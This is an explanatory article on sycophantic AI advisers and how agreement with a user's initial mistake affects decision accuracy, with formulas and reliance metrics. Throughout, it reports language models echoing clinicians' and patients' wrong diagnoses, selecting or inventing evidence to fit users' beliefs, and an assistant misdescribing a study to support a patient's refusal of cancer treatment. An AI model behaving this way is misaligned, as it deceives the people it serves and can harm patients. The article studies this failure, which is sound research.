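# Sycophantic AI advice and the quality of decisions that start from a mistake

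## What it means for an AI adviser to confirm a user's mistake

In AI research, sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with its users or flatter them whether or not they are right. This matters for decisions because people often come to an AI assistant with a tentative answer, such as a diagnosis, a forecast, or a choice between investments. If that answer is wrong, an assistant that agrees with it misses a chance to correct it and may also persuade the person to stop checking.

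### One decision in three steps

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with chest pain and breathlessness and diagnoses pneumonia. The patient actually has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The doctor types the history and test results into an AI assistant, adds that pneumonia looks likely and antibiotics are the next step, and asks for its assessment. The reply ranks pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis and supports the antibiotics. The doctor prescribes them and does not order a scan for a clot.

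The doctor's own diagnosis is the *initial judgment*, the reply is the *advice*, and the prescription is the *final decision*. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) simulated the first two steps with 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave each model the case alone, and then with notes from a fictional clinician whose list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one. With the notes, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, included the correct diagnosis in its own list 29.8 percentage points less often. The average drop across 21 model configurations was 5.4 points, and some newer models barely changed. Lopez and colleagues call the effect "content steering". The model repeats the clinician's ideas in what looks like independent analysis, so it is hard to notice where they came from.

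Psychologists study this sequence as the *judge-advisor system*, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor can only inform it. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) reviews 143 studies of advice and describes the usual laboratory version. A participant answers a question, sees an anonymous peer's answer, and then gives a revised answer. The difference between the participant's two answers shows the effect of the advice. Researchers have since used software as the advisor. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence, read an AI's prediction with its explanation, and predicted again.

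An anonymous peer in such an experiment gives *independent advice*, because the peer does not know the participant's first answer. But when a doctor tells a chatbot "I think this is pneumonia", the model produces its reply from text that includes the doctor's initial judgment, so the advice can shift towards it.

### Right and wrong users, right and wrong advice

The user's initial judgment and the AI's advice can each be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) counted all four in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, using a study of 109 physicians who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The physicians diagnosed the lesions alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the output of an AI system that had never seen their answers.

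| | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 853 cases, of which 795 ended right | 146 cases, of which 82 ended right |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 359 cases, of which 199 ended right | 150 cases, of which 19 ended right |

The lower row covers decisions that start from a mistake. When the physician was wrong and the AI was right, physicians corrected their diagnosis 55% of the time. When both were wrong in the same way, which is called *false confirmation*, only 13% of diagnoses ended up right. Across both cells, the *correction rate*, the share of initially wrong judgments that end up right after advice, was 43%.

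None of these false confirmations was sycophantic, because the system had no access to the physicians' diagnoses. They were *coinciding errors*, and they were fairly common. The AI was wrong on 29% of the lesions that physicians had misjudged, compared with 15% of those they had judged correctly, presumably because some lesions are hard for everyone.

A sycophantic adviser adds false confirmations by agreeing with mistakes it could have corrected. The skin-lesion counts give a rough idea of the effect. In the 359 cases where the AI could have corrected the physician's answer, 199 diagnoses ended up right. If the AI had repeated the physician's answer instead, and physicians had then changed their minds as rarely as they did in the other 150 cases, about 45 would have ended up right. But in 64 cases, a physician dropped a correct diagnosis after the AI gave the wrong one, and an AI that repeated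 the physician's answer would have prevented most of those losses.

False confirmation is easy to overlook in an experiment because it usually produces no visible change. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) tested its design on ten students and found that none of them changed a yes-or-no decision when the advice matched it. The main experiment therefore showed advice only when it disagreed with the participant. This saves time when measuring how far people follow an adviser, but it excludes every case in which someone keeps a wrong answer that they might have abandoned after better advice.

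### What counts as sycophantic agreement

*Sycophantic agreement* means that a model endorses a user's claim because the user made it, and would otherwise have answered differently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. A model that answers 5 to this user but 6 to the plain question has taken its answer from the user. A reply that matches the user's mistake does not prove sycophancy, since the model might have made the same mistake unprompted. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore analyse only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer.

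*Sycophantic confirmation* occurs when an AI adviser confirms a mistake the user has already made. It differs from automation bias, in which a person does not check a machine's output and so follows its wrong advice or misses something it failed to flag.

Comparison with a neutral question greatly changes estimates of how much a model copies from a user. When Lopez and colleagues showed models a good clinician's notes, the models listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 93.5% of runs. They also did so in 65.8% of runs without the notes, so copying does not explain all of the overlap.

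When the user also gives reasons, it is harder to tell whether a model agrees "because the user said it." Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, presented models with a physician's wrong answer backed by a plausible but invented rationale, and the models gave up about 30% of their initially correct answers. A human colleague might also yield to a convincing argument, so this result does not separate deference from poor judgment of evidence. Another of their experiments isolated deference by giving GPT-4o an answer without reasons and changing only the job title of the person it came from. Where the model and the clinician disagreed, the model switched 2.0% of the time for a medical student and 12.8% for a specialist.

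Agreement can be sycophantic even when the user is right. Vennemeyer and colleagues label all agreement with a correct user "genuine agreement", which keeps their categories simple, but a model can reach a correct answer by copying the user. In the study of clinicians' notes, a list that contained the right diagnosis raised the models' chance of including it by 20.4 points on average. Lopez and colleagues attribute part of that gain to passive echoing, which can help or harm depending on what the clinician wrote.

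Flattering a user is different from confirming their mistake. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how favourably it evaluates the position or the person. A model can call a question brilliant and still answer that 18 − 12 is 6. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two behaviours can also be changed separately inside the model. They averaged a model's internal activations over replies that showed a given behaviour, did the same for replies that did not, and took the difference as a "direction" for that behaviour. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model endorse more false claims and hardly changed how often it praised the user. Adding the direction for praise made it praise the user more often, with little effect on how often it endorsed false claims. A developer who makes a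 model flatter users less may therefore not reduce its agreement with their errors.

A chatbot can also sound warm while correcting a user's mistake. For *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) built two chatbots to help novices fix faulty machine-learning programs. One endorsed the novices' misconceptions and the other corrected them, but the two were similar in sentiment. The correcting chatbot could open with "Great idea" before explaining the problem. Of the 24 participants, 71% reported no difference between the chatbots. However, tone and agreement seem to influence each other in training. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to be warmer validated incorrect beliefs more often.

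### Why training can produce it

Developers refine a language model by scoring its replies to many prompts and adjusting it to make high-scoring replies more likely. Part of the score reflects human approval, and people may rate agreement and flattery more favourably than correction. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, explains that the model can then learn to agree with users even when they are wrong. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users who tried the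 new version before its release liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The problem continued after the withdrawal. In October 2026, Manoranjan and colleagues reported on nine models that each diagnosed a case, after which a simulated patient insisted on a different, wrong diagnosis without mentioning any new symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of the two most widely used chat assistants, did better, but they still adopted the wrong diagnosis in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively, when it was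 a close alternative to the right one.

### Confidence, choice and accuracy

Those figures describe what models reply, not how the replies affect people. A reply can change how sure a person is, what they choose, or whether the choice is right. The assistant's reply may make the doctor with the pneumonia diagnosis more confident without changing what they prescribe or whether it is right.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Everett and colleagues ran a trial in which one group of physicians wrote down their own diagnosis before consulting an AI system. Afterwards, 97% of that group agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Increased confidence was plainly more common than improved scores, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because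 the 97% is a share of physicians and the 36% is a share of cases.

Changing a choice can also make it better or worse. In the skin-lesion study, physicians changed 340 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, 218 from wrong to right and 122 from right to wrong. The total number of changes measures how much the system influenced physicians, but not whether it helped them.

Some decisions have no correct answer to check them against. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had people make incentivised choices, from forecasting the stock market to deciding how much money to give another participant. For the gift, they could measure whether a chat with an AI moved people further towards what they were already inclined to do, but they could not call any amount a mistake. They also point out that other recent experiments on sycophancy have mostly examined beliefs and attitudes,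 which leaves open what people go on to choose.

When a decision starts from a mistake, the outcome of interest is accuracy. An assistant's agreement could remove the benefit that its advice would otherwise bring, or it could leave people worse off than if they had used no AI. To test the first possibility, researchers have to compare a sycophantic assistant with one that agrees less, as Bo and colleagues did with their two chatbots. To test the second, they need a *no-AI control*, a group that makes the same decisions without AI advice. Conlon and Schwardmann included one, but many studies of sycophancy do not.

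When an assistant agrees with a doctor's mistaken plan to prescribe antibiotics, the harm depends on what the doctor would have done otherwise. If the doctor would have prescribed them anyway, the assistant missed a chance to correct the mistake but did no further damage. If the doctor would have called a colleague or ordered a scan to be safe, agreeing did more harm than saying nothing.

Manoranjan and colleagues recount a case that shows how serious the second possibility could be. In 2025 Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, believed wrongly that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make his condition worse. His AI assistant supported the belief, citing a study that it misdescribed. His son consulted two doctors who had written the study, and both contradicted the assistant. Riley still refused treatment. By the time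 he relented it was too late, and he died of the cancer. Manoranjan and colleagues describe the assistant both as convincing Riley and as reinforcing what he believed, so their account leaves unclear where the error began. No one can know whether Riley would have accepted treatment without the assistant.

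## What advice is worth when it depends on the user's first answer

Simple arithmetic shows when an agreeable assistant merely fails to help and when it does harm. It starts from a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong.

### A formula for accuracy

Let *p* be the probability that the user's initial judgment is right, and *q* the probability that the adviser would be right without seeing it. Assume for now that the two err independently. With probability *s*, the adviser repeats the user's answer instead of giving its own. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) defines a similar "sycophancy rate", which is 0 for a model that always reports its own view and 1 for a model that always follows the user. If the adviser disagrees, the user switches with probability *r*. If it agrees, the user keeps the initial judgment.

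Advice can change the user's answer only when the two disagree, which requires the adviser to have answered for itself. That happens with probability 1 − *s*. Switching then corrects a mistake if the user is wrong and the adviser right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*q*. It introduces a mistake if the user is right and the adviser wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). The difference between these two probabilities is *q* − *p*, so:

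final accuracy = *p* + (1 − *s*) × *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Suppose a user gets 60 of 100 questions right, an adviser answering independently would get 80 right, and the user always switches when contradicted (*p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.8, *r* = 1). An independent adviser corrects 32 of the user's 40 mistakes but leads the user to change 12 right answers to wrong ones, so final accuracy is 80%. If the adviser copies the user's answer half the time, it corrects 16 mistakes and causes 6 new ones, and accuracy is 70%. If it always copies, accuracy stays at 60%. False confirmations, where the adviser agrees with a wrong answer, rise from 8 to 24 to 40 across the three cases.

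An adviser that always copies the user's first answer therefore loses the gain from good advice but does not make the user less accurate. An adviser that copies only some of the time still helps. This is consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which an ordinary model was measurably sycophantic and still improved accuracy.

When the adviser is less accurate than the user, copying the user's answer protects the user from worse advice. If the figures are swapped, so that the user is right 80% of the time and the adviser 60%, a user who always defers to the independent adviser falls to 60% accuracy. An adviser that only copies leaves accuracy at 80%. A specialist who consults a weak model and cannot tell when to ignore it is therefore better off if the model repeats their answer than if it gives its own.

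The formula holds even if the errors are not independent, because the chances of correcting and of introducing an error differ by *q* − *p* no matter how the mistakes overlap. Using a single *r* is a bigger simplification, because it means assuming that users can't tell good advice from bad. In the skin-lesion study by Wies and colleagues, physicians could tell the difference, but only slightly, switching in 55% of disagreements when the AI was right and 44% when it was wrong.

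The formula also assumes that the adviser is equally likely to copy the user whether its own answer is right or wrong. Copying does more harm than the formula implies if the adviser mostly gives up correct answers, and less if it mostly gives up wrong ones. Atwell, Heydari and Sicilia (2025), in *BASIL*, point out that a user's opinion is evidence, which a rational adviser should take into account. If an adviser is only 55% sure of its answer to a particular question, and knows that this user is right 60% of the time, it should adopt the user's answer. The *s* in the formula stands for copying beyond such reasonable updating, so counting how often a model changes its answer would overstate it.

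### When agreement replaces a check

In the formula, a user who hears agreement keeps their initial judgment, as they would have without an adviser. But people without an adviser often check their answer, and an adviser's agreement may stop a user from checking.

Suppose again that 60% of initial judgments are right. Without AI, the user rechecks them and corrects a quarter of the mistakes, which raises accuracy to 70%. With an AI adviser that always agrees, the user feels reassured, checks less carefully and corrects only 5% of the mistakes, so accuracy is 62%. Comparing answers before and after the advice would show a gain of 2 percentage points, and only a comparison with a no-AI control would show that the adviser lowered final accuracy by 8 points.

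An adviser that copies the user's answer only some of the time can offset this loss by correcting mistakes. The table combines the two examples under three assumptions: users adopt the adviser's answer when it disagrees with theirs, they may recheck their own answer when the adviser agrees, and rechecking never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

| How often the adviser copies | Accuracy if users check as well as they would without AI | Accuracy if agreement cuts the rescue rate to 5% |
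|---|---|---|
| Never | 82% | 80% |
| Half the time | 76% | 71% |
| Always | 70% | 62% |

Without AI, accuracy is 70%. If users check less when the adviser agrees with them, they would do better without it once it copies their first answer more than about 57% of the time. If users keep checking as before, no amount of copying leaves them worse off. The exact figures depend on the invented inputs, but a good adviser can replace a lot of checking and still improve accuracy.

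There is evidence that people put in less effort when they have advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to judge whether statements were true and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*). Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. Still, AI assistance raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, and the researchers estimate that the lost effort only slightly reduced the quality of participants' own information.

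The AI in that experiment had not seen the participants' answers, so its advice gave them new information even as they put in less effort. Users who put in less effort because an adviser has echoed their own answer don't get any new information.

### How much agreement should count for

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, tells the user how much confidence agreement justifies. In the example with 100 questions, an independent adviser agrees with 48 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The user is therefore right in 48 of 56 cases of agreement, and agreement should raise confidence from 60% to 86%. An adviser that copies half the time agrees with 54 right answers and 24 wrong ones, which justifies only 69%. If the adviser always copies, confidence should stay at 60%. In general:

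confidence after agreement = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The adviser agrees with a right answer with probability *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q* and with a wrong one with probability *b* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). As *s* rises, *a* and *b* get closer, so agreement becomes less informative.

In this model, a sycophantic adviser objects less often than an independent one, but its objections deserve as much weight. The independent adviser contradicts 12 right answers and 32 wrong ones, and the adviser that copies half the time contradicts 6 and 16. In both cases, an answer the adviser contradicts has a 27% chance of being right.

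A sensible person may skip a useful check because they give too much weight to an adviser's agreement. Suppose a check is worth the trouble whenever the chance of a mistake is above 20%. When the adviser that copies the user's answer half the time agrees, the chance of a mistake is 31%, so the user should check. A user who believes the adviser is independent will put the chance at 14% and skip the check.

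Treating two sources as independent when they share evidence is an error economists call *correlation neglect*. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show how much independence can matter. They imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag on its own means a 6.5% chance of disease, and a second, independent flag raises that to 83.1%. If the AI had copied the doctor's flag, the chance would still be 6.5%, but a doctor who did not know it was a copy might start treatment.

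Misplaced confidence can make numerical estimates less accurate even when nobody skips a check. Suppose a forecaster's background knowledge points to 100 and an equally reliable piece of new evidence points to 120. The best estimate is 110. If an adviser repeats 120 and the forecaster counts it as a separate source, the estimate moves to about 113. Under Amin and colleagues' formula for this kind of double-counting, an exact copy raises the expected squared error by 11%. This effect does not appear in two-option questions, because greater confidence in an answer does not change the answer.

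Amin and colleagues mainly study an AI that shares some of the user's evidence, rather than one that copies the user's opinion. When the user already knows less than half of the AI's evidence, the AI's advice helps on average, even if the user double-counts the shared evidence. When the user already knows more than half, a weak AI does harm, and the accuracy it needs to be useful rises with the overlap.

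*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves that when there are only two possible states of the world, advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision for a user who understands it correctly, however much less the user checks because of it. In the paper's model, the user receives advice, updates correctly, and then chooses how much more information to gather, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty that information removes. So in the example where accuracy falls from 70% to 62%, the loss comes from treating the echo as evidence, since a user who recognised it as an echo would have checked as before.

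With three states the guarantee fails. In Chen and colleagues' example, a treatment is very helpful to the 10% of patients with a severe condition, mildly helpful to another 30%, and harmful to the remaining 60%. Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests. The researchers then add an AI that identifies severe cases perfectly and reports nothing else. The doctor treats those patients, but further tests on everyone else are no longer worth the effort. The doctor therefore neither tests nor treats the others, including those who would have benefited mildly. The average benefit to patients falls by 17.6%, although the doctor has behaved rationally and is better off once the saved effort is counted. Even advice that is accurate and independent of the user's opinion can therefore do harm if it leads the user to stop checking.

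### Evidence chosen to fit the user's view

An assistant can also be sycophantic in its choice of facts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model an assistant that supplies examples typical of a world in which the user's hypothesis is true. The user updates by Bayes' rule but, unaware of this selection, treats the examples as typical of the real world. Batista and Griffiths show that such a user grows more confident in the hypothesis without getting any closer to the truth.

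Suppose a user knows that a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but not which side. The user guesses heads. Instead of reporting real tosses, the assistant makes up tosses that fit the guess, 70% of them heads. After one report, the user's confidence in heads rises on average from 50% to 58%. After ten reports, typically seven heads and three tails, it is about 97%. The user's confidence would rise just as much if the coin favoured tails.

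Another user who started by guessing tails would become just as sure of tails. If half of all users guess each way, their average belief in heads stays at 50% even as each user becomes certain. The group learns nothing about the coin because the reports depend only on the users' guesses.

The examples can all be true. If someone suspects that a food gives them headaches, an assistant can list real cases of people who got a headache after eating it and leave out the many who felt fine. Checking each case for accuracy would not reveal the omission. Batista and Griffiths also tested their prediction on 557 people, and the results supported it.

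The derivation holds only if the user does not know how the assistant chose its examples. A user who knew that the assistant generated them entirely from the user's own guess could ignore them, since they would look the same whichever hypothesis was true. That would prevent the false confidence, but the user would still learn nothing from the examples.

### Long conversations and users who expect flattery

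In practice, users seldom know how sycophantic an assistant is. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated both users who had no suspicion and users who had to work it out. Each simulated user starts undecided about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. A conversation has 100 rounds, and each round goes as follows:

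1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe will say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot usually reports one of them at random. But with a fixed probability, the sycophancy rate, it instead reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence.
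4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate and counted how often the user became more than 99% sure of the false answer at any point. This almost never happened when the chatbot was impartial and the user assumed it was. It was significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of just 10%, and it happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic. An always sycophantic chatbot gives the user no evidence about the world. It reinforces the opinion that the user voices early on, which is a matter of chance.

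Sycophancy did harm even without false statements. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled unsuspecting users less often than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero. They then simulated a sycophantic chatbot that chose which evidence to report but could report only true evidence. Users reached false certainty much less often, but the risk still rose with the sycophancy rate and was already significantly higher at 10%.

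These users get information only from the chatbot. The researchers chose plausible parameters but did not fit them to data, so the results show that false certainty can arise this way, but not how often it does. A related mathematical model with different assumptions is more reassuring. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), users keep reasoning soundly with a flattering assistant as long as the feedback between their beliefs and its replies stays below a critical strength.

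Chandra and colleagues then warned users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. These informed users understood how it would choose its replies, but had to infer from the conversation how often it was sycophantic. They were far safer than unsuspecting users. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the paper's chart for informed users has a scale that runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for unsuspecting ones. Informed users' risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. It began to fall at 60%, because a chatbot that flatters most of the time is easy to detect.

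The chatbot that reported only true evidence misled informed users more often than the one that could invent evidence, probably because selecting among real facts leaves fewer statistical traces. Informed users' risk of being misled was significantly raised at sycophancy rates of 20% and above.

When the sycophancy rate was high, informed users on average worked out that the chatbot was unreliable and stopped giving its replies much weight. They mostly avoided false certainty, but their average belief stayed close to the 50% at which they started.

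## Measuring reliance when the decision begins with a human judgment

Researchers who study how advice changes decisions need a record of people's initial judgments. If a doctor's final diagnosis matches the AI's, the doctor may have adopted it from the AI or held it all along.

### Scoring disagreements

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two scores for tasks in which every answer is either right or wrong. They use only the cases where the user and the AI disagree, which can end in four ways:

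| Initial judgment and advice | User switches to the advice | User keeps the initial judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **User wrong, AI right** | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| **User right, AI wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

*Relative AI reliance* measures how often users who start out wrong accept right advice. *Relative self-reliance* measures how often users who start out right resist wrong advice:

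relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and someone with perfectly appropriate reliance would score 1 on each. The physicians in the skin-lesion study by Wies and colleagues scored 0.55 for AI reliance and 0.56 for self-reliance.

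Neither score means much without the other. A user who switches in 30% of disagreements, whether the advice is right or wrong, scores 0.3 for AI reliance and 0.7 for self-reliance. The 0.7 reflects only a reluctance to switch, though it could be mistaken for skill at spotting wrong advice. If the two scores add up to about 1, the user is not telling good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easy these measures are to misread. They asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the verdict scored 0.30 for AI reliance and 0.72 for self-reliance. This means that they switched 30% of the time when the AI was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, which is hardly any difference, yet Schemmer and colleagues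 take the scores as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. This group scored higher for AI reliance, at 0.39, and about the same for self-reliance, at 0.69. Advice raised its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and lowered the first group's by 1.6.

A single combined score can also hide whether people are telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. They made people follow the AI more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

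### Scoring numerical estimates

For forecasts and other numerical estimates, researchers usually measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a forecaster first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 110. The weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the forecaster ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

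If the advice equals the forecaster's first estimate of 100, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The forecaster may have become much more confident or cancelled a plan to gather more data, but the formula can't measure either effect. Advice close to the first estimate can make the weight misleadingly large. If the advice is 101 and the forecaster moves to 105 after some further thought, the weight is 5, although the advice probably had little to do with the change.

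Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under what influence* that the weight of advice also does not show whether the change made the estimate better or worse. This matters when a sycophantic adviser shifts its number towards the user's. Suppose the true value is 140, the user's first estimate is 100, and the user always moves halfway to the advice. An independent adviser that says 140 brings the user to 120. A sycophantic adviser that lowers its answer from 140 to 120 brings the user only to 110. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, but the final error is 20 with the independent adviser and 30 with the sycophantic one.

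### Why these scores leave out agreement

Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which the user's initial judgment matches the advice. If the final decision is also the same, the answers don't show whether the user relied on the AI or on themselves. If the user and the AI are both wrong and the user then finds the right answer, the user has followed neither the advice nor the initial judgment, so the researchers do not count this as reliance.

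Others have adopted the same rule. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and say that reliance "cannot be defined" when the two match. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, also treat such cases as invalid for measuring reliance. In their experiment, 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. With three options, the user and the AI can be wrong in different ways, for example if one says influenza and the other dengue when the patient has a cold. This kind of disagreement does not fit any of Schemmer and colleagues' four outcomes. It is not false confirmation either, because the AI has not endorsed the user's mistake.

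Researchers who want to know whom people follow in a dispute can reasonably leave out cases where the adviser agrees with the person's initial judgment. But the scores then miss every mistake that a sycophantic adviser endorses.

### An example with 100 cases

Suppose again that a user initially gets 60 of 100 questions right and that an adviser answering independently would get 80 right. The previous section assumed that the user always switches when contradicted. Here, a user who is wrong accepts correct advice 75% of the time, and a user who is right rejects wrong advice 50% of the time. Users keep their answer when the adviser agrees with it. The table compares an independent adviser with one that copies the user's answer half the time.

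| | Independent adviser | Adviser that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| User right, advice right | 48 | 54 |
| User right, advice wrong | 12, of which 6 end right | 6, of which 3 end right |
| User wrong, advice right | 32, of which 24 end right | 16, of which 12 end right |
| User wrong, advice wrong | 8, none of which end right | 24, none of which end right |
| **Relative AI reliance** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
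| **Relative self-reliance** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Final accuracy** | 78% | 69% |
| **Correction rate** | 60% | 30% |
| **Right answers spoiled** | 10% | 5% |

The reliance scores are identical because users respond to disagreement in the same way, but the copying adviser disagrees with them half as often. It corrects 12 of the 40 initial mistakes instead of 24, and it makes 3 of the 60 right answers wrong instead of 6. Final accuracy is 9 points lower, but the two scores do not reflect this difference.

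The correction rate does reveal this, because it is calculated over all 40 mistakes, including those the adviser endorsed. The share of right answers spoiled is likewise calculated over all 60 right answers. A study needs both figures, since an adviser that never disagrees would spoil no right answers but would have a correction rate of zero. Its reliance scores would be undefined, because both ratios would be 0/0.

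Copying also makes the scores less precise. Campagner and colleagues note that ratios like these tend to have wide margins of error because they use only part of the data. In the example, the two scores together use 44 cases when the adviser is independent but only 22 when it copies.

A sycophantic adviser can raise relative AI reliance while fewer mistakes get corrected. Suppose that in 16 of the 32 cases where the independent adviser could correct a mistake, it makes a strong argument and users always accept it. In the other 16, its argument is weaker and users accept it half the time. Relative AI reliance is 24/32, or 0.75. If the adviser becomes sycophantic and agrees with the user whenever its argument would be weak, only the 16 strong cases remain as disagreements. Users accept the advice in all of them, so relative AI reliance rises to 1. But users now correct only 16 of the 40 mistakes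 instead of 24, so the correction rate falls from 60% to 40%.

### How much users lose by relying badly

Guo and colleagues instead ask how much better people could have done with the advice they had. Older definitions count every wrongly accepted or rejected recommendation as one error. But when the AI and the user are about equally likely to be right, relying on the less reliable one makes little difference on average. Guo and colleagues therefore measure mistakes by how much they lower the expected payoff, which can simply be the number of right answers.

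They compare actual users with an ideal user who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the better one. For example, suppose an attentive user could sort the 44 disagreements with the independent adviser into two kinds. On 28 familiar problems, the AI is right 26 times and the user twice. On 16 unusual ones, the AI is right 6 times and the user 10 times.

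1. Always following the AI gives 80 right answers. This is the *rational baseline*, the best result from sticking to either the AI or the human throughout.
2. The ideal user follows the AI on the 28 familiar problems and ignores it on the 16 unusual ones. Adding the 48 cases where both were right from the start gives 84 right answers, the *rational benchmark*.
3. The actual user follows the AI in 30 disagreements and ends with 78 right answers, 6 fewer than the benchmark.
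4. An ideal user who had to follow the AI in exactly 30 disagreements would choose the 28 familiar problems and 2 of the unusual ones. This would give 83.5 right answers on average.

The difference between 84 and 83.5 is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between 83.5 and 78 is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. This user follows the AI about as often as they should, but has trouble recognising when it is likely to be wrong. To make studies comparable, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 4 answers. That gives a reliance loss of 12.5% and a discrimination loss of 137.5%. The total exceeds 100% because the user would have done better by always following the AI.

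The split can change how a study's results are interpreted. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following its advice on the wrong questions, so just making people more sceptical would not have helped much. The main reanalysis used a generous benchmark, in which the ideal user effectively knows who was right in each case, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

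For a sycophantic adviser, these losses are as uninformative as the reliance scores. If the adviser copies the user's answer half the time, every count of disagreements in the example halves. The baseline falls to 70, the benchmark to 72 and the user's result to 69. The reliance loss stays at 12.5% and the discrimination loss at 137.5%, while the user's total loss shrinks from 6 right answers to 3. That is fair to the user, who could have got at most 72 right with such advice. The harm done by copying is the fall in the benchmark from 84 to 72, and a researcher can calculate the 84 only by finding out what the adviser would have said independently.

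### Measures that include agreement

Some measures do count cases in which the user and the AI agree. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten followed Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Ten used an older definition, under which people over-rely whenever their final answer matches wrong advice, whatever they thought beforehand. The other two used a scheme that covers every combination of initial judgment, advice and final decision.

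By the older definition, users in the 100-case example over-rely on 14 of the independent adviser's 20 wrong answers (70%) and 27 of the copying adviser's 30 (90%). The rate rises because the copying adviser confirms more of the users' mistakes, but a researcher might conclude that the users had become more gullible.

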